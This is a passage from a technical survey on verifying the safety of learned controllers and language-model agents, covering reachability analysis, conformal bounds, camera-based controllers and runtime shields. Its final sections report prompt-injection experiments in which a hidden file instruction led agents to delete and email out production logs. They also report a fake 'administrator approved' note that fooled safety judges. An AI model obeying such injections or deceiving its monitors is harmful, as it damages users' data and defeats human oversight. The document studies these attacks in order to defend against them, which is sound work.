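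Researchers can also prove that parts of the verifier's code are correct. In *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine*, Davis, Sha and colleagues (2026) did this for the part of the verifier VERAPAK that splits the input region into pieces. They modelled the algorithm in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, and proved that the splitting is correct and always finishes. The proof does not cover the routines that analyze each piece, which are interchangeable.

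In a closed loop, a result about the neural network is only one step in a longer argument about the physical system it controls. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) describes a way to pass results from network verifiers to general proof assistants such as Isabelle, where an engineer can prove the rest. The proof assistant currently accepts the verifier's answer without checking it. According to the paper, it should be able to check the whole argument once verifiers export proofs.

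### Comparing the model with the real system

No proof checker can tell whether the brakes of a particular car are as good as the model assumes. That takes measurements.

*Conformance testing* compares recorded runs of the real system with the model. At each step, the engineer computes the difference between the measured next state and the model's prediction for the same state and command u:

rₜ = xₜ₊₁ − f(xₜ, uₜ)

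If the model adds disturbances to the next state, every rₜ has to lie in the disturbance set W. One value outside W shows that the model or a sensor is wrong. The engineer then enlarges W and runs the verifier again.

The barrier function for the car approaching a wall relies on the brakes always providing at least 5 m/s² of deceleration. At 4.6 m/s², the car would need 43.5 m to stop from 20 m/s instead of 40 m. A single test stop that weak would disprove the assumption, but no number of successful tests can prove it. Even 1,000 independent stops without a failure show only, with 95% confidence, that braking is weaker than 5 m/s² in at most about 0.3% of stops under the same conditions. The guarantee for all cases therefore rests on an assumption with only statistical support, and that support covers worn tyres and wet roads only if the tests included them.

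A developer can add a safety margin by making W larger than any difference seen so far. The competition's benchmarks contain almost no such margin. In the versions that Akinwande and colleagues list, only Unicycle has a nonzero disturbance, which changes the car's acceleration by at most 0.0001. Realistic margins can weaken the guarantee considerably. In the vertical collision-avoidance proof, wider ranges for the pilots' accelerations removed most of the guaranteed separation. Timing should have a margin too. For the pendulum, a developer would prove the requirement for every interval between, say, 0.04 and 0.06 seconds.

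The system can also check assumptions while it runs. After each step, a *runtime monitor* tests whether the measured state lies in the set the model predicted. If it does not, the monitor hands control to a simpler backup controller. The backup needs its own guarantee, under weaker assumptions that still hold after the original ones have failed.

The monitor has to detect the problem early enough, which is not always possible. A car can measure how well its brakes work only by braking. If it starts to brake 40 m from the wall at 20 m/s and then measures a deceleration of 4.6 m/s², the monitor has detected a broken assumption, but the car will still hit the wall. A brief brake test earlier in the drive would help, as would a sensor that detects slippery roads. For each assumption in the proof, a developer should ask whether its failure would be visible before the system depends on it.

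### What aviation regulators ask for

Aviation has the most detailed proposals for turning such concerns into requirements. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued guidance on machine learning in 2024 and proposed detailed specifications in November 2025. Both cover systems that assist people or work in a team with them, but not systems that act without human oversight.

Under the 2024 guidance, a proof about the trained network would be one piece of evidence among many. The applicant must describe the system's operating conditions and show that the training and test data represent them. The applicant must also show that the network performs well on new data and that small changes to the input don't cause large changes in the output. A 2023 report by EASA and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace examined how formal methods could supply some of this evidence.

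In its guidance, EASA distinguishes the trained model from the version that runs on the aircraft. Developers often convert or compress a network for its final hardware, so EASA asks them to verify the converted version too. This at least partly addresses the rounding problem, although a test on the final hardware covers only the inputs tested.

After approval, the system should monitor whether it is still within its specified operating conditions, and the operator should record data so that engineers can reassess its safety in service.

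Existing rules for aircraft software also apply to the verifier. A developer who relies on a tool's results without checking them by other means has to get the tool qualified. That would be a heavy burden for a large research verifier that depends on commercial solvers and graphics processors. A small proof checker should be much easier to qualify, so developers of verifiers have a practical reason to make their tools export proofs.

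## What if the agent sees through a camera or its environment is poorly known?

The proofs described so far need equations for the plant and a policy that receives a few numbers, such as a speed and a distance. Many agents receive camera images instead, and no known equation gives the image a camera records in a given state. The image also depends on the light, the weather, dirt on the lens and everything else in view. Without such an equation, an analyst cannot work out which inputs the policy may receive.

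Allowing a range of values for each pixel does not solve the problem. Suppose a black image, 8 pixels high and 16 wide, shows a runway's centreline as a white vertical line in either column 8 or column 9. Ranges that cover both images must let all 16 pixels in those columns vary from black to white. They allow 65,536 images made only of black and white pixels, and just two of those show the line correctly. The others show a broken line, two lines or none, and the proof fails if the network steers badly on any of them. If the line could be in any column, the ranges would allow every possible image.

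### A generator in place of the camera

Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, replaced the camera with a second neural network. They studied an aircraft taxiing along a runway at 5 m/s with a camera on its right wing. The state is the aircraft's distance p from the centreline, in metres, and its heading error θ, in degrees. A network estimates both from a grayscale image of 8 by 16 pixels, and a simple rule sets the steering angle in degrees:

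steering angle = −0.74 × (estimated p) − 0.44 × (estimated θ)

The generator from a *generative adversarial network* (GAN) replaces the camera. A GAN consists of two networks trained against each other. The generator produces an image for a given state, and the discriminator is trained to distinguish generated images from real ones. The generator also receives two *latent variables*, extra inputs that account for differences between images taken in the same state, such as how much of the dashed centreline is visible. Joining the generator to the controller gives a single network with four inputs instead of 128, which existing verifiers can handle.

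Katz and colleagues trained the generator on 10,000 images from a flight simulator, all from the same 200 m of one runway. Because their verifier needed a plain ReLU network, they trained a smaller network, with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, to imitate the generator. They divided the states into 16,384 cells, bounded the steering angle in each cell over all values of the latent variables, and followed the possible transitions between cells. The aircraft provably stays on the runway unless it starts near an edge and points outward. From any start within 10 m of the centreline and 10 degrees of the right heading, it reaches a region near the centre within 16 seconds and stays there.

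The guarantee applies only to images that the generator can produce, and nothing proves that a real camera won't produce others. To estimate how well the generator covers real images, Katz and colleagues computed the distance from each training image to the closest generated one. This test gives little evidence about other runways or weather, and even a close match is not enough, because a network can react differently to two nearly identical images. They also narrowed the range of each latent variable from [−1, 1] to [−0.8, 0.8] after their first results revealed faulty images near the ends of the range. This choice seems reasonable, but it limits the guarantee to images generated from the narrower range.

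### Verifying larger generators

Closed-loop analysis of the joined network still has the usual sources of looseness. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) reduces them in two ways. *Composition* adds the plant's equations to the joined network, much as CLIPPER does. *Unrolling* chains several control steps into one larger network, so the tool rounds its result to whole grid cells less often. On the taxiing problem, the invariant set shrank from 661 cells with the earlier method to 383 with composition alone and 240 with two unrolled steps.

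Their second test was a car that must brake to avoid hitting a stationary vehicle. The car starts up to 60 m away at up to 30 m/s, and its controller receives a 32 by 32 pixel image 20 times a second. When Cai and colleagues analyzed one step at a time, they could not prove any of 10,000 cells safe, even those where the car was far away and barely moving.

The grid causes this failure. Each cell is 0.6 m long, and a car in the slowest row moves at most 1.5 cm per step. If it starts at the near edge of its cell, it crosses into the next one, and the analysis then assumes it could be anywhere in that cell. When this error repeats at every step, the analysis allows the car to cross the whole 60 m grid in 100 steps, or 5 seconds, although at 0.3 m/s it would need 200 seconds. Unrolling two steps proved 384 cells safe and three steps proved 2,669, but 3,868 remained undecided. Slowing the controller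 to 10 commands a second left only 7.4% undecided because the analysis rounds positions to whole cells less often, though the slower controller drives slightly worse.

The proof may also allow for very little variation between images. The generator's four latent variables each range only from −0.01 to 0.01. GANs usually draw these variables from a standard normal distribution during training, and if this one did, a given variable would fall in that range less than 1% of the time.

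Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, used latent variables with a physical meaning, such as the lighting. Their generator, which they call a world model, first computes the scene's geometry from the state. The latent variables z then only rescale and shift each channel h of the image:

new h = (1 + γ(z)) × h + β(z)

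where γ and β are affine functions of z. A box of latent values therefore corresponds to a definite range of conditions. This design suits changes in brightness or colour better than, say, a new object on the road.

On held-out colour images from a driving simulator, the world model scored 0.823 for structural similarity, where 1 is a perfect match. A GAN with about 130 times as many parameters scored 0.489. The proof allows the lighting to change at every step, 20 times a second. This assumption is sound but makes the result somewhat more conservative.

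Akinwande and colleagues also combined random simulation, forward analysis, splitting and backward analysis in one procedure. They applied it to the earlier grayscale GAN and to their colour world model:

| Generator | Procedure | Verified | Falsified | Undecided | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grayscale GAN | Three unrolled steps | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| Grayscale GAN | Combined | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
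| Colour world model | Combined | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

Most of the falsified cells result from the car's limited braking, not from the controller. Full braking slows the car at 7.9 m/s², so from about 32% of the starting states it would crash whatever the controller did.

Backward analysis verified 3,774 of the grayscale cells, more than any other part of the procedure. The procedure has so far reached only three of the undecided colour cells. Akinwande and colleagues estimate that the full colour benchmark, which has only two state variables and icon-sized images, would take about 3,600 GPU-hours, or 150 days on one GPU.

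The colour results also use a simpler image network than the original benchmark's *attention* network, the type used in large AI models. In about ten GPU-hours, the procedure verified 120 cells with the simpler network and 10 with an attention network of the original size. But the attention network estimated distances more than twice as accurately, with an average error of 0.17 m instead of 0.38 m. A developer may therefore have to choose between a more accurate network and one that is easier to verify.

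### Bounding the error instead of the image

Many camera-based controllers first estimate the state and then act on the estimate. An analyst can then leave the images out and bound the error e of the estimate:

estimated state = x + e, with each eᵢ between −ēᵢ and ēᵢ

The taxiing controller shows how such errors matter. If the errors are constant, the aircraft settles where the steering angle is zero, which is at

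p = −eₚ − 0.59 e_θ

A network that always reads the position 4 m too high and the heading 10 degrees too high would therefore hold the aircraft 9.9 m from the centreline, almost at the runway's edge. Errors that change over time can do more harm because they can make the aircraft approach the edge at an angle.

Lin and colleagues search for the worst sequence of errors with the fixed-policy version of Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, in which the error acts as a second disturbance:

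V(x, t) ≈ min { l(x), min over d and e of V(x + Δ f(x, π(x + e), d), t + Δ) }

For a simple controller, the method can find the worst error at each grid point exactly. For a neural network, it uses α,β-CROWN to bound the network's commands over all the estimates the error allows, then assumes the worst command within those bounds.

They applied the method to the taxiing controller with an aircraft that starts on the centreline. The bounds ē came from the network's errors on a test set of simulator images. The aircraft stayed on the runway for 20 seconds when the bounds covered up to 99.68% of the observed errors. Each calculation took at most two seconds. The solution is computed on a grid, so it is strictly an approximation rather than a proof.

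About one test image in 300 falls outside these bounds. If the network reads one image per second and the errors are independent, about 6% of 20-second runs contain at least one reading outside them. Such a reading may not cause an accident, but the analysis can no longer rule one out. The guarantee is certain if the error bounds hold, but the evidence that they hold is statistical.

The same calculation can help choose a controller. When the bounds covered 99.7% of the errors, the original controller was no longer safe, but some others were. Controllers that reacted too strongly to the position estimate overcorrected and ran off the runway. Those that relied too heavily on the heading estimate drifted off while appearing aligned.

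Lin and colleagues' second case is a lunar rover that drives at 1 m/s in the dark. The error in its estimated position grows by 0.1 m per second in each direction until the rover turns on its headlights, which use a lot of energy but reset the error to zero. The analysis computes how long the rover can safely drive without lights from each state. In a separate test with one obstacle, Lin and colleagues compared their method with NNV, which propagates sets. NNV's set of potentially unsafe states was 1.9 times as large by volume for a half-second horizon and 3.2 times as large for a 2.5-second horizon, because of the wrapping effect.

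### Calibrating the error on recorded runs

*Conformal prediction* produces a bound on the error that holds with a known probability. The developer records the errors in calibration runs that played no part in training, sorts them, and uses one of the largest as the bound. With 99 errors, for example, the 95th smallest has at least a 95% chance of being at least as large as the error in a new run, because the new error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. The only assumption is that the new run comes from the same conditions as the calibration runs.

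In a closed loop, the bound must hold at every step. Suppose a run has 90 steps and should stay within its bounds with 95% probability. Calibrating each step separately allows a failure probability of only 0.05/90 per step, which requires at least 1,799 runs and usually gives loose bounds. If the developer instead records only the largest error in each run, 19 runs are enough. But a single bound for the whole run can be much too large for the steps where the network's estimates are accurate.

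In *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025) therefore divide the states into regions and calibrate a separate bound for each. They use these bounds in an ordinary reachability analysis. In one test, a network estimates a car's position on a hill from deliberately blurred images. With seven regions, the reachable sets were 21% smaller in total than with the best method that varies the bound over time, but the computation took 256 hours instead of 48. In another test, a model racing car steers by *LiDAR*, a sensor that measures distances with laser beams. With 95% confidence, the car stays at least 21 cm from the walls during a 5-second turn, compared with 20 cm for the time-based method.

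These guarantees are statistical, so up to 5% of runs may leave the bounds even under the conditions used for calibration, although leaving them does not necessarily lead to a crash. A change in conditions can also break the guarantees. For example, a bound calibrated on clear images might not hold on blurred ones.

### When the plant's equations are unknown

Engineers often have recordings of a system but no reliable equations for it. Alanwar, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis from Noisy Data*, compute reachable sets that cover every model consistent with the recordings. Suppose that a system follows

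x′ = ax + w, with w between −0.1 and 0.1

where a is unknown. If the state moves from 1 to 0.55, a must lie between 0.45 and 0.65. If it later moves from 2 to 0.98, a must also lie between 0.44 and 0.54. Only values from 0.45 to 0.54 fit both measurements. From a start in [−1, 1], the next state is therefore within [−0.64, 0.64], close to the exact range of [−0.6, 0.6] if the true value of a is 0.5. For systems with many variables, Alanwar and colleagues store the possible models in a *matrix zonotope*, which is a zonotope whose centre and generators are matrices.

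This guarantee is certain if the noise never exceeds its assumed limit. A single larger disturbance in the recordings can exclude the true model. Sometimes we can detect this mistake from the data. For example, if a third measurement required a to be at least 0.6, no model would fit all three measurements. But a wrong limit can also go unnoticed, and Gaussian noise has no limit.

Nonlinear systems need a further assumption, because measurements at a few states do not restrict what happens between them. Alanwar and colleagues assume a known Lipschitz constant. If the constant is 2 and the nearest measured state is 0.1 away, the next state can differ from the one recorded after that measurement by at most 0.2, plus noise. Some methods estimate the constant from the steepest change in the data. Without noise, this estimate is never too high, but it can be too low if the function has a steep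 section between measurements. *Online Data-Driven Reachability Analysis using Zonotopic Recursive Least Squares* (2025) therefore warns that its guarantee may not hold while data are sparse.

A *Gaussian process* replaces the fixed limits with probabilities. It predicts the next state and a standard deviation σ, which grows with distance from the data. Under suitable assumptions, the true function that determines the next state stays within a set multiple of σ of the prediction everywhere, with high probability. The main assumption is that this function is as smooth as the chosen model requires, so an abrupt change, such as a wheel losing its grip, can break the guarantee.

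Other learned models can give statistical guarantees. In *Data-driven Reachability Verification with Probabilistic Guarantees under Koopman Spectral Uncertainty*, Ding and Deka (2025) represent nonlinear motion by a linear operator that acts on functions of the state, and bound the error from estimating it with limited data. They can then compute when the system will reach a target set with a chosen probability. In *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis via Diffusion Models with PAC Guarantees*, Huang, Xie and colleagues (2026) train a *diffusion model*, the kind of neural network behind many image generators, on recorded runs. They treat states that the network reconstructs poorly as unreachable, and calibrate the cut-off on data to limit the probability of excluding a reachable state.

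A set of reachable states calibrated directly on recorded states can become invalid when the controller changes. If the recordings come from a cautious driver, the set will not cover the states an aggressive driver reaches. In *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead calibrate only the prediction error of a fitted model. They compute all the states the model predicts for any permitted start and command, then enlarge that set by the calibrated error. In their experiments, these sets still contained over 99% of runs on average after the starts and the controller changed, while sets calibrated directly on the states lost coverage. The formal guarantee covers only the original conditions, because the model's errors may be larger elsewhere.

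*Data-driven Reachable Set Estimation with Tunable Adversarial and Wasserstein Distributional Guarantees* (2026) addresses changed conditions with a guarantee that weakens gradually as the new distribution moves away from the old one. A developer still needs a limit on how much conditions will change.

### How much clean test runs prove

Conformal prediction guarantees 95% coverage on average over possible calibration sets, but coverage with a particular set may be lower. Huang, Zhang and colleagues calculate that with 100 calibration runs, the true coverage is below 95% about 44% of the time. A developer needs at least 59 calibration runs to be 95% confident that their particular set gives at least 95% coverage of new runs.

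The number 59 comes from a simple rule that applies to any test. If each run fails with probability p, then N independent runs all succeed with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. Setting this to 0.05 gives the highest failure probability that is still consistent with the result at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ 3/N

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded. 59 clean runs support a limit of about 5%, and 3,000 support a limit of 0.1%. One failure in 3,000 runs raises the limit to about 0.16%.

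A failure rate of one in a thousand may not be good enough, because a fleet of 1,000 robots that each do ten jobs a day could then have ten failures every day. Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes 3 million runs without a failure.

The limit applies only to the policy and conditions tested. If the developer retrains the network, the count starts again. Runs that share the same few rooms or the same weather are not independent, so they provide less evidence than their number suggests. Choosing the best of several versions also weakens the evidence. If 20 versions of a policy each fail once in a thousand runs on average, about one will complete 3,000 runs without a failure by luck.

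An agent with a small probability of failure can also still fail in the worst case. Lin and colleagues simulated the rover 10,000 times from each starting state, with random errors in its estimated position. From many of these states, no run ended in a collision, which supports an upper limit of 0.03% on the probability of collision. But their analysis found sequences of errors that lead to a collision from those same states.

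### Robot policies that follow instructions

Many recent robots use a *vision-language-action model*, a large network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (Corsi, Kim and Fox, 2026) describes such models as far too large and complex for existing verifiers. They often have billions of parameters, while the attention network in the braking benchmark has 1.7 million and took about an hour of computing per cell to verify. Manganaris and colleagues observe that the complexity that made learned robot policies useful also seems to limit confidence in them.

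Developers therefore rely mainly on training and on external limits. *An Anatomy of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) describes explicit rules that restrict a robot's actions and training methods that penalize dangerous behaviour. *ShieldVLA* (2026) trains a network to estimate the Hamilton–Jacobi value function directly from images, then uses that estimate to steer further training away from unsafe states. Across five benchmarks, this reduced a measure of unsafe behaviour by 57% on average compared with an earlier method, but this experimental result does not bound what the robot can do.

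Corsi and colleagues verify only a small part of the policy. A large model interprets the image and instruction and passes a short list of numbers, each between −1 and 1, to a network with two layers of 32 neurons. This small network also receives LiDAR distances or the robot's position, and it chooses the final action. A typical requirement is that it must not choose "forward" when an obstacle is close ahead. The check covers every list of numbers the large model could send, so the result does not depend on whether that model interpreted the scene correctly.

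For an indoor robot with an off-the-shelf vision-language-action model, this method certified 91% of the small network's possible inputs in 45 minutes. Even this certificate is statistical, because the tool finds safe regions by sampling points. With 99.99% confidence, at most 0.5% of the certified volume is wrongly certified. Elsewhere, a shield checks each action while the robot runs and replaces unsafe ones. In simulation, this removed all the violations but lowered the success rate from 80% to 68%.

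Corsi and colleagues also tested the design on a real robot, with a different large model. The robot had no collisions in 18 runs with the shield, but collided in 28% of runs without it. By the exact form of the 3/N rule, 18 runs without a collision are consistent with a collision rate of up to 15%.

The certificate covers only single decisions. Extending it to whole runs would require a model of how the robot and the obstacles move, as in any other reachability analysis. The requirements must also be about quantities that simple sensors measure. Corsi and colleagues give the example of a robot that should not put a glass near the edge of a table. LiDAR distances alone cannot identify the glass, so that requirement depends on the large model, which nobody can yet verify.

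## Can the outcomes of a language-model agent be bounded?

A language model becomes an agent when a program lets it use tools. The program gives the model a goal in plain language, and the model replies with a *tool call*, such as a command to read a file, send an email or run code. The program carries out the call, adds the result to the transcript and prompts the model for the next call. This repeats until the task is finished. In control engineering terms, the model is the policy and the surrounding software is the plant.

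The methods for vehicles and robots do not carry over to this loop. Its state includes the whole transcript, which grows with every call, and every file, mailbox and database the agent can reach. Nobody knows how to define useful bounds on a set of transcripts, and similar transcripts can have very different outcomes, since changing "archive" to "delete" can destroy a year of records. The actions are text and code, so one tool that runs code permits an unlimited number of actions. Like the models behind robots that follow instructions, the model is also far too large for existing verifiers. Even a proof about one model would soon be out of date, because developers often replace the model within months.

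### Letting the model do anything the interface permits

The main alternative is to assume that the model may make any call its interface permits, at the worst possible moment, and to bound the consequences without proving anything about the model. In the loop that halves its state, this assumption made the interval bounds grow rapidly because it ignored the policy's good behaviour. The assumption is more useful for software agents because the developer can change what the interface permits. A *shield* between the model and its tools blocks certain calls in certain states. If no sequence of the remaining calls can cause harm, it does not matter how the model chooses among them.

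In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) worked out which rules a shield can enforce. His example is an assistant that handles email and payments. One rule caps the total it may transfer to any recipient in a day, and another forbids it from sending anything after the user revokes access. A shield can enforce both by keeping running totals and a flag for revoked access, and blocking any call that would break a rule.

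Ray proved that a shield can enforce a rule without blocking any harmless call only if every violation occurs at a definite call that the shield can recognize in advance. The rule "a confirmation must eventually follow every payment" fails this test. The payment itself doesn't break the rule, and once it goes through, the shield can't reverse it or make the agent confirm it.

There is also no general algorithm for deciding whether a set of rules would ever block anything if the rules can use two counters that go up and down and can be tested for zero. Ray proves this using the same two-counter machines that Schilling and Zimmermann use in their proof about neural network controllers. Spending caps and rate limits need only counters that go up. If rules use only such counters and meet some further restrictions, an algorithm can decide whether they would ever block anything.

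### A bound on the risk, computed from logs

A shield that makes harm impossible may leave the agent too few actions to do its task. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Baheri and Wei, October 2026) proposes a shield that instead limits the probability of harm within a fixed number of calls, T.

An engineer chooses a few yes-or-no facts to replace the transcript. For an agent that works on files, the facts are whether it is in the protected directory, has write access, has received confirmation, and has already issued a destructive call. The 16 possible combinations of these facts are the states of a finite abstraction. The engineer also sorts the tool calls into a short list of types. One of these, HALT, hands control to a human and ends the task.

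The method makes four assumptions:

- The current facts and the type of call determine the probabilities of the next facts, whatever else the transcript contains. This is the *Markov assumption*.
- Harm is permanent, so an agent that has entered an unsafe state stays there.
- The agent can always halt, and halting is safe.
- The environment responds to a call in the same way whichever model issues it.

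Let Vₖ(s) be the highest possible probability of harm within k calls from state s, over every way of choosing permitted calls. It is 0 after HALT, and otherwise follows the same recursion as the failure bounds for Markov decision processes, with the permitted calls as the choices:

Vₖ(s) = max over permitted calls a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) Vₖ₋₁(s′)

where P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that call a leads from s to s′, and the sum runs over the possible next states.

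Suppose that writing a file destroys data 1% of the time and otherwise changes nothing. Then V₁ is 0.01, V₂ is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0199, and V₁₀ is 0.096. The worst agent writes a file at every step. An agent that studies the whole transcript, or picks calls at random, is no more likely to destroy data, because under the Markov assumption a call's effect depends only on the call and the current state.

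The bound still holds if the model is replaced, because the calculation uses the permitted calls, not the model that chooses among them. But the environment, interface, permissions, chosen facts and definition of harm must stay the same.

### Estimating the probabilities

Nobody knows the true probabilities for real software, so Baheri and Wei estimate them from logs of earlier tasks. For each combination of state and call, they take the observed frequencies and allow every distribution whose total absolute difference from them is at most

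β = √( (2/n) × ln( (2ᵐ − 2)R/δ ) )

Here n is the number of logged uses, m is the number of possible results (at least two), R is the number of state–call pairs, and δ is the accepted probability that the logs are misleading. The calculation of Vₖ then uses the most harmful distribution allowed, which moves up to β/2 of the probability from the least dangerous results to the most dangerous.

These sets can be wide. Suppose the logs contain 1,000 writes, 10 of which destroyed data, and there are 200 pairs and δ = 0.05. Then β is 0.134, so a write might destroy data up to 7.7% of the time. The bound on the chance that at least one of ten writes destroys data is 55%, while the true chance is 9.6%. With 100,000 logged writes and the same failure rate, the bound falls to 15.5%. If the developer can't log that many writes, the shield has to forbid the call.

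An agent might stop using a tool after its first failure, so the number of logged uses can depend on the results. A formula for a fixed sample size then no longer applies. Baheri and Wei therefore fix n for each pair before looking at the logs and use only the first n results. If a pair has fewer than n results, they ignore those results and allow any distribution over the possible results.

The engineer has to list the possible results of each call, but not their probabilities. If the logs contain no uses of a call in some state, the analysis assumes that the call always produces the worst result on the list, so the logs don't need to contain any accidents.

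To build the shield, an algorithm starts with every call permitted and forbids one call in one state at a time until the bound is within the developer's budget. It prioritises forbidding calls when this lowers the risk a lot but rarely affects the task, and it tries to keep the goal reachable. It always meets the budget eventually, because an agent that may only halt has zero risk. The confidence sets cover all state-call pairs at once, so the developer can use the same logs to choose the shield and to certify it.

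### Tests on a grid and a file system

Baheri and Wei first tested the method on a 7-by-7 grid, where they knew the true probabilities. The agent must cross from one corner to the opposite corner within 16 moves. The nine central cells are unsafe, and each move slips with probability 0.16. Without a shield, the worst agent reaches the unsafe cells almost every time. With logs from 12,000 episodes and a risk budget of 0.10, the certified risk was 0.072 and the true worst-case risk was 0.009.

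The bound is therefore sound here but eight times too high. More logs tighten it. For the same shield, the certified risk fell from 0.189 with 3,000 episodes to 0.023 with 120,000. The shield also forbade about half of the available moves, but would have forbidden only about a quarter if the method could have used all the logged results. Baheri and Wei repeated the experiment with 100 independent sets of logs at each of two sizes, and the true risk stayed below the certified risk every time.

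The second test was a simulated file system with six types of call. The agent's task is to make an authorized change to the protected production directory after receiving confirmation. It can cause harm in two ways: by gaining write access to production before confirmation and then writing or deleting there, or by deleting files elsewhere and then sending an email. The logs came from 4,000 episodes of a competent scripted agent that never did either. Baheri and Wei built five shields from these logs and ran an adversarial agent behind each:

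| Shield | Certified risk | Adversary's success | State–call pairs forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats estimated probabilities as exact | 0 | 100% | 0% |
| Certifies only the agent that produced the logs | 0, for that agent | 100% | 0% |
| Forbids anything logged fewer than 10 times | None | 0% | 80.2% |
| Uses Bayesian estimates | 0 | 0% | 8.3% |
| Baheri and Wei | 0 | 0% | 4.2% |

The first shield failed because it gave zero probability to accidents missing from the logs. Baheri and Wei's shield stopped the adversary by forbidding four of the 96 pairs, and the competent agent still completed its task 99% of the time.

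They then put language models behind the same shield without recomputing it. The models came from the Qwen2.5 family, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, each in a deterministic and a randomized setting. Together with the scripted agent, this made seven controllers with 150 episodes each. In 39 of the 150 episodes, the first file the agent read contained a *prompt injection*, a hidden instruction to delete the production logs and email them out. When the shield blocked a call, the program asked the model for another, and it halted the task after the fourth refusal in a row. The results for four of the controllers were:

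| Controller | Harm without shield | Harm with shield | Success without shield | Success with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted agent | 0% | 0% | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 70.7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 78.7% | 0% | 3.3% | 38.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.7% | 0% | 55.3% | 55.3% |

None of the 1,050 shielded episodes ended in harm. Without the shield, the injection succeeded against the 7B model in 31 of 39 attacks. The 3B model became more useful with the shield, because it tended to request write access too early and, when the shield blocked it, went back to get the confirmation it had skipped.

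By the 3/N rule, 1,050 episodes without harm support an upper limit of about 0.3% on the average rate of harm. But these episodes mostly test whether the software works as intended. The certificate had already ruled out harm in this sandbox, and Baheri and Wei wrote the sandbox themselves, so its rules match the chosen facts.

### What the certificate depends on

In the file-system test, the certified risk of zero came from the engineer's list of possible results, not from the statistics. Each confidence set leaves some probability for every listed result, however many logs there are. A bound of zero therefore almost certainly means that no sequence of permitted calls, with any of their listed results, ends in harm.

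The guarantee holds only if the list includes every possible result. Including impossible results loosens the bound but doesn't invalidate it. In a real file system, for example, deleting a file through a link can affect a directory other than the one the agent appears to be in. A list written for an isolated test environment would omit any effects outside that environment. In September 2026, the AI company Anthropic reported in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* that a misconfiguration had connected several tests to the real internet, although the models' instructions described the tests as simulations without internet access.

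The experiment also used models much weaker than current ones. This does not affect the bound if the assumptions hold, because the bound covers every possible way of choosing calls. But a more capable model is more likely to find any gap in the list.

Whether the Markov assumption holds depends on which facts the engineer includes in the state. Baheri and Wei test it by checking whether the next state still depends on the previous state once the current state and call are known. They found no such dependence in either environment. When they removed the fact recording confirmation, the test detected the problem in four of the seven pairs with enough data. They note that the test can reveal an inadequate set of facts, but passing it does not prove that a set is adequate.

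If the assumption is only slightly wrong, the bound rises only slightly. If the rest of the transcript can change the probabilities by at most η, measured in the same way as β, the bound rises by at most Tη/2. For ten calls (T = 10), η must be 0.01 or less to guarantee a rise of no more than 0.05. The test cannot confirm a value that small, because random noise alone can produce differences of about 0.17 on the grid.

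Calls that contain free text are hard to sort into types. An email asking a colleague to delete the database and one suggesting lunch are both "send" calls, but their consequences differ. The engineer would have to divide "send" into types according to what the message might lead people to do. Calls to a tool that runs arbitrary code are even harder to sort, since almost anything could be on the tool's list of results. Halting may also be unsafe, for instance when the agent is halfway through moving a company's records to a new system.

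### Rules that need judgement

Some rules depend on what a text means. In Ray's third example, the assistant may not email personal data to anyone not on an approved list. Simple code can check the list, but deciding whether a message contains personal data requires a judge, often another language model, and the judge will sometimes be wrong.

Ray tested 23 such judges on 132 short instructions, 97 ordinary and 35 malicious, and used conformal prediction to set each judge's threshold. To keep the rate of missed violations to 5%, every judge had to block everything. We can learn little about the judges from this, because a 5% limit needs at least 19 malicious instructions for calibration and only about half of the 35 were available. With a 10% limit, the model Gemma-2-9B missed only 1% of the malicious instructions but blocked 78% of the ordinary ones.

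An attacker can also target the judge. A 16-token note claiming that an administrator had approved the request raised the share of missed violations by 20 to 60 percentage points for eight of 11 judges. A threshold calibrated on ordinary violations therefore provides no guarantee against an attacker who knows about the judge.

Blocking a call also changes what the agent does next. Ray ran a 7-billion-parameter agent for 949 episodes with and without a judge. One judge cut successful attacks from 45 to 4, but it blocked 78% of calls, and task completion fell from 25% to 18%. In a separate comparison on 389 matched tasks, 34 attacks succeeded only without the judge and 5 succeeded only with it. Transcripts of an agent without a shield therefore can't show how safe it will be with one. Baheri and Wei's bound avoids this problem because it covers whatever the agent tries after a refusal.

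Preventing individual bad actions does not guarantee that an agent finishes its work safely. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies of specifying, checking and enforcing safety rules for language-model agents. In one, a system blocked 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. No other group has replicated this result. Shields can still help. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) describes simple checks that raised task success by stopping agents from corrupting a database beyond repair.

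### Analyzing the program around the model

A developer can also analyze the ordinary code that calls the model. Many agents run inside a *workflow graph*, which fixes the possible steps and which steps can follow which. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) automatically extracts this graph from programs written in four common agent frameworks, then searches it for paths that break a rule.

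For the rule "a human must approve an email before the agent sends it", the tool tracks the current step and whether a human has given approval on the way there. It explores every reachable combination of the two. If it can reach "send" without approval, it returns the path that led there. There are at most twice as many combinations as steps, so the search is fast. It took less than a second on graphs with up to 5,000 steps.

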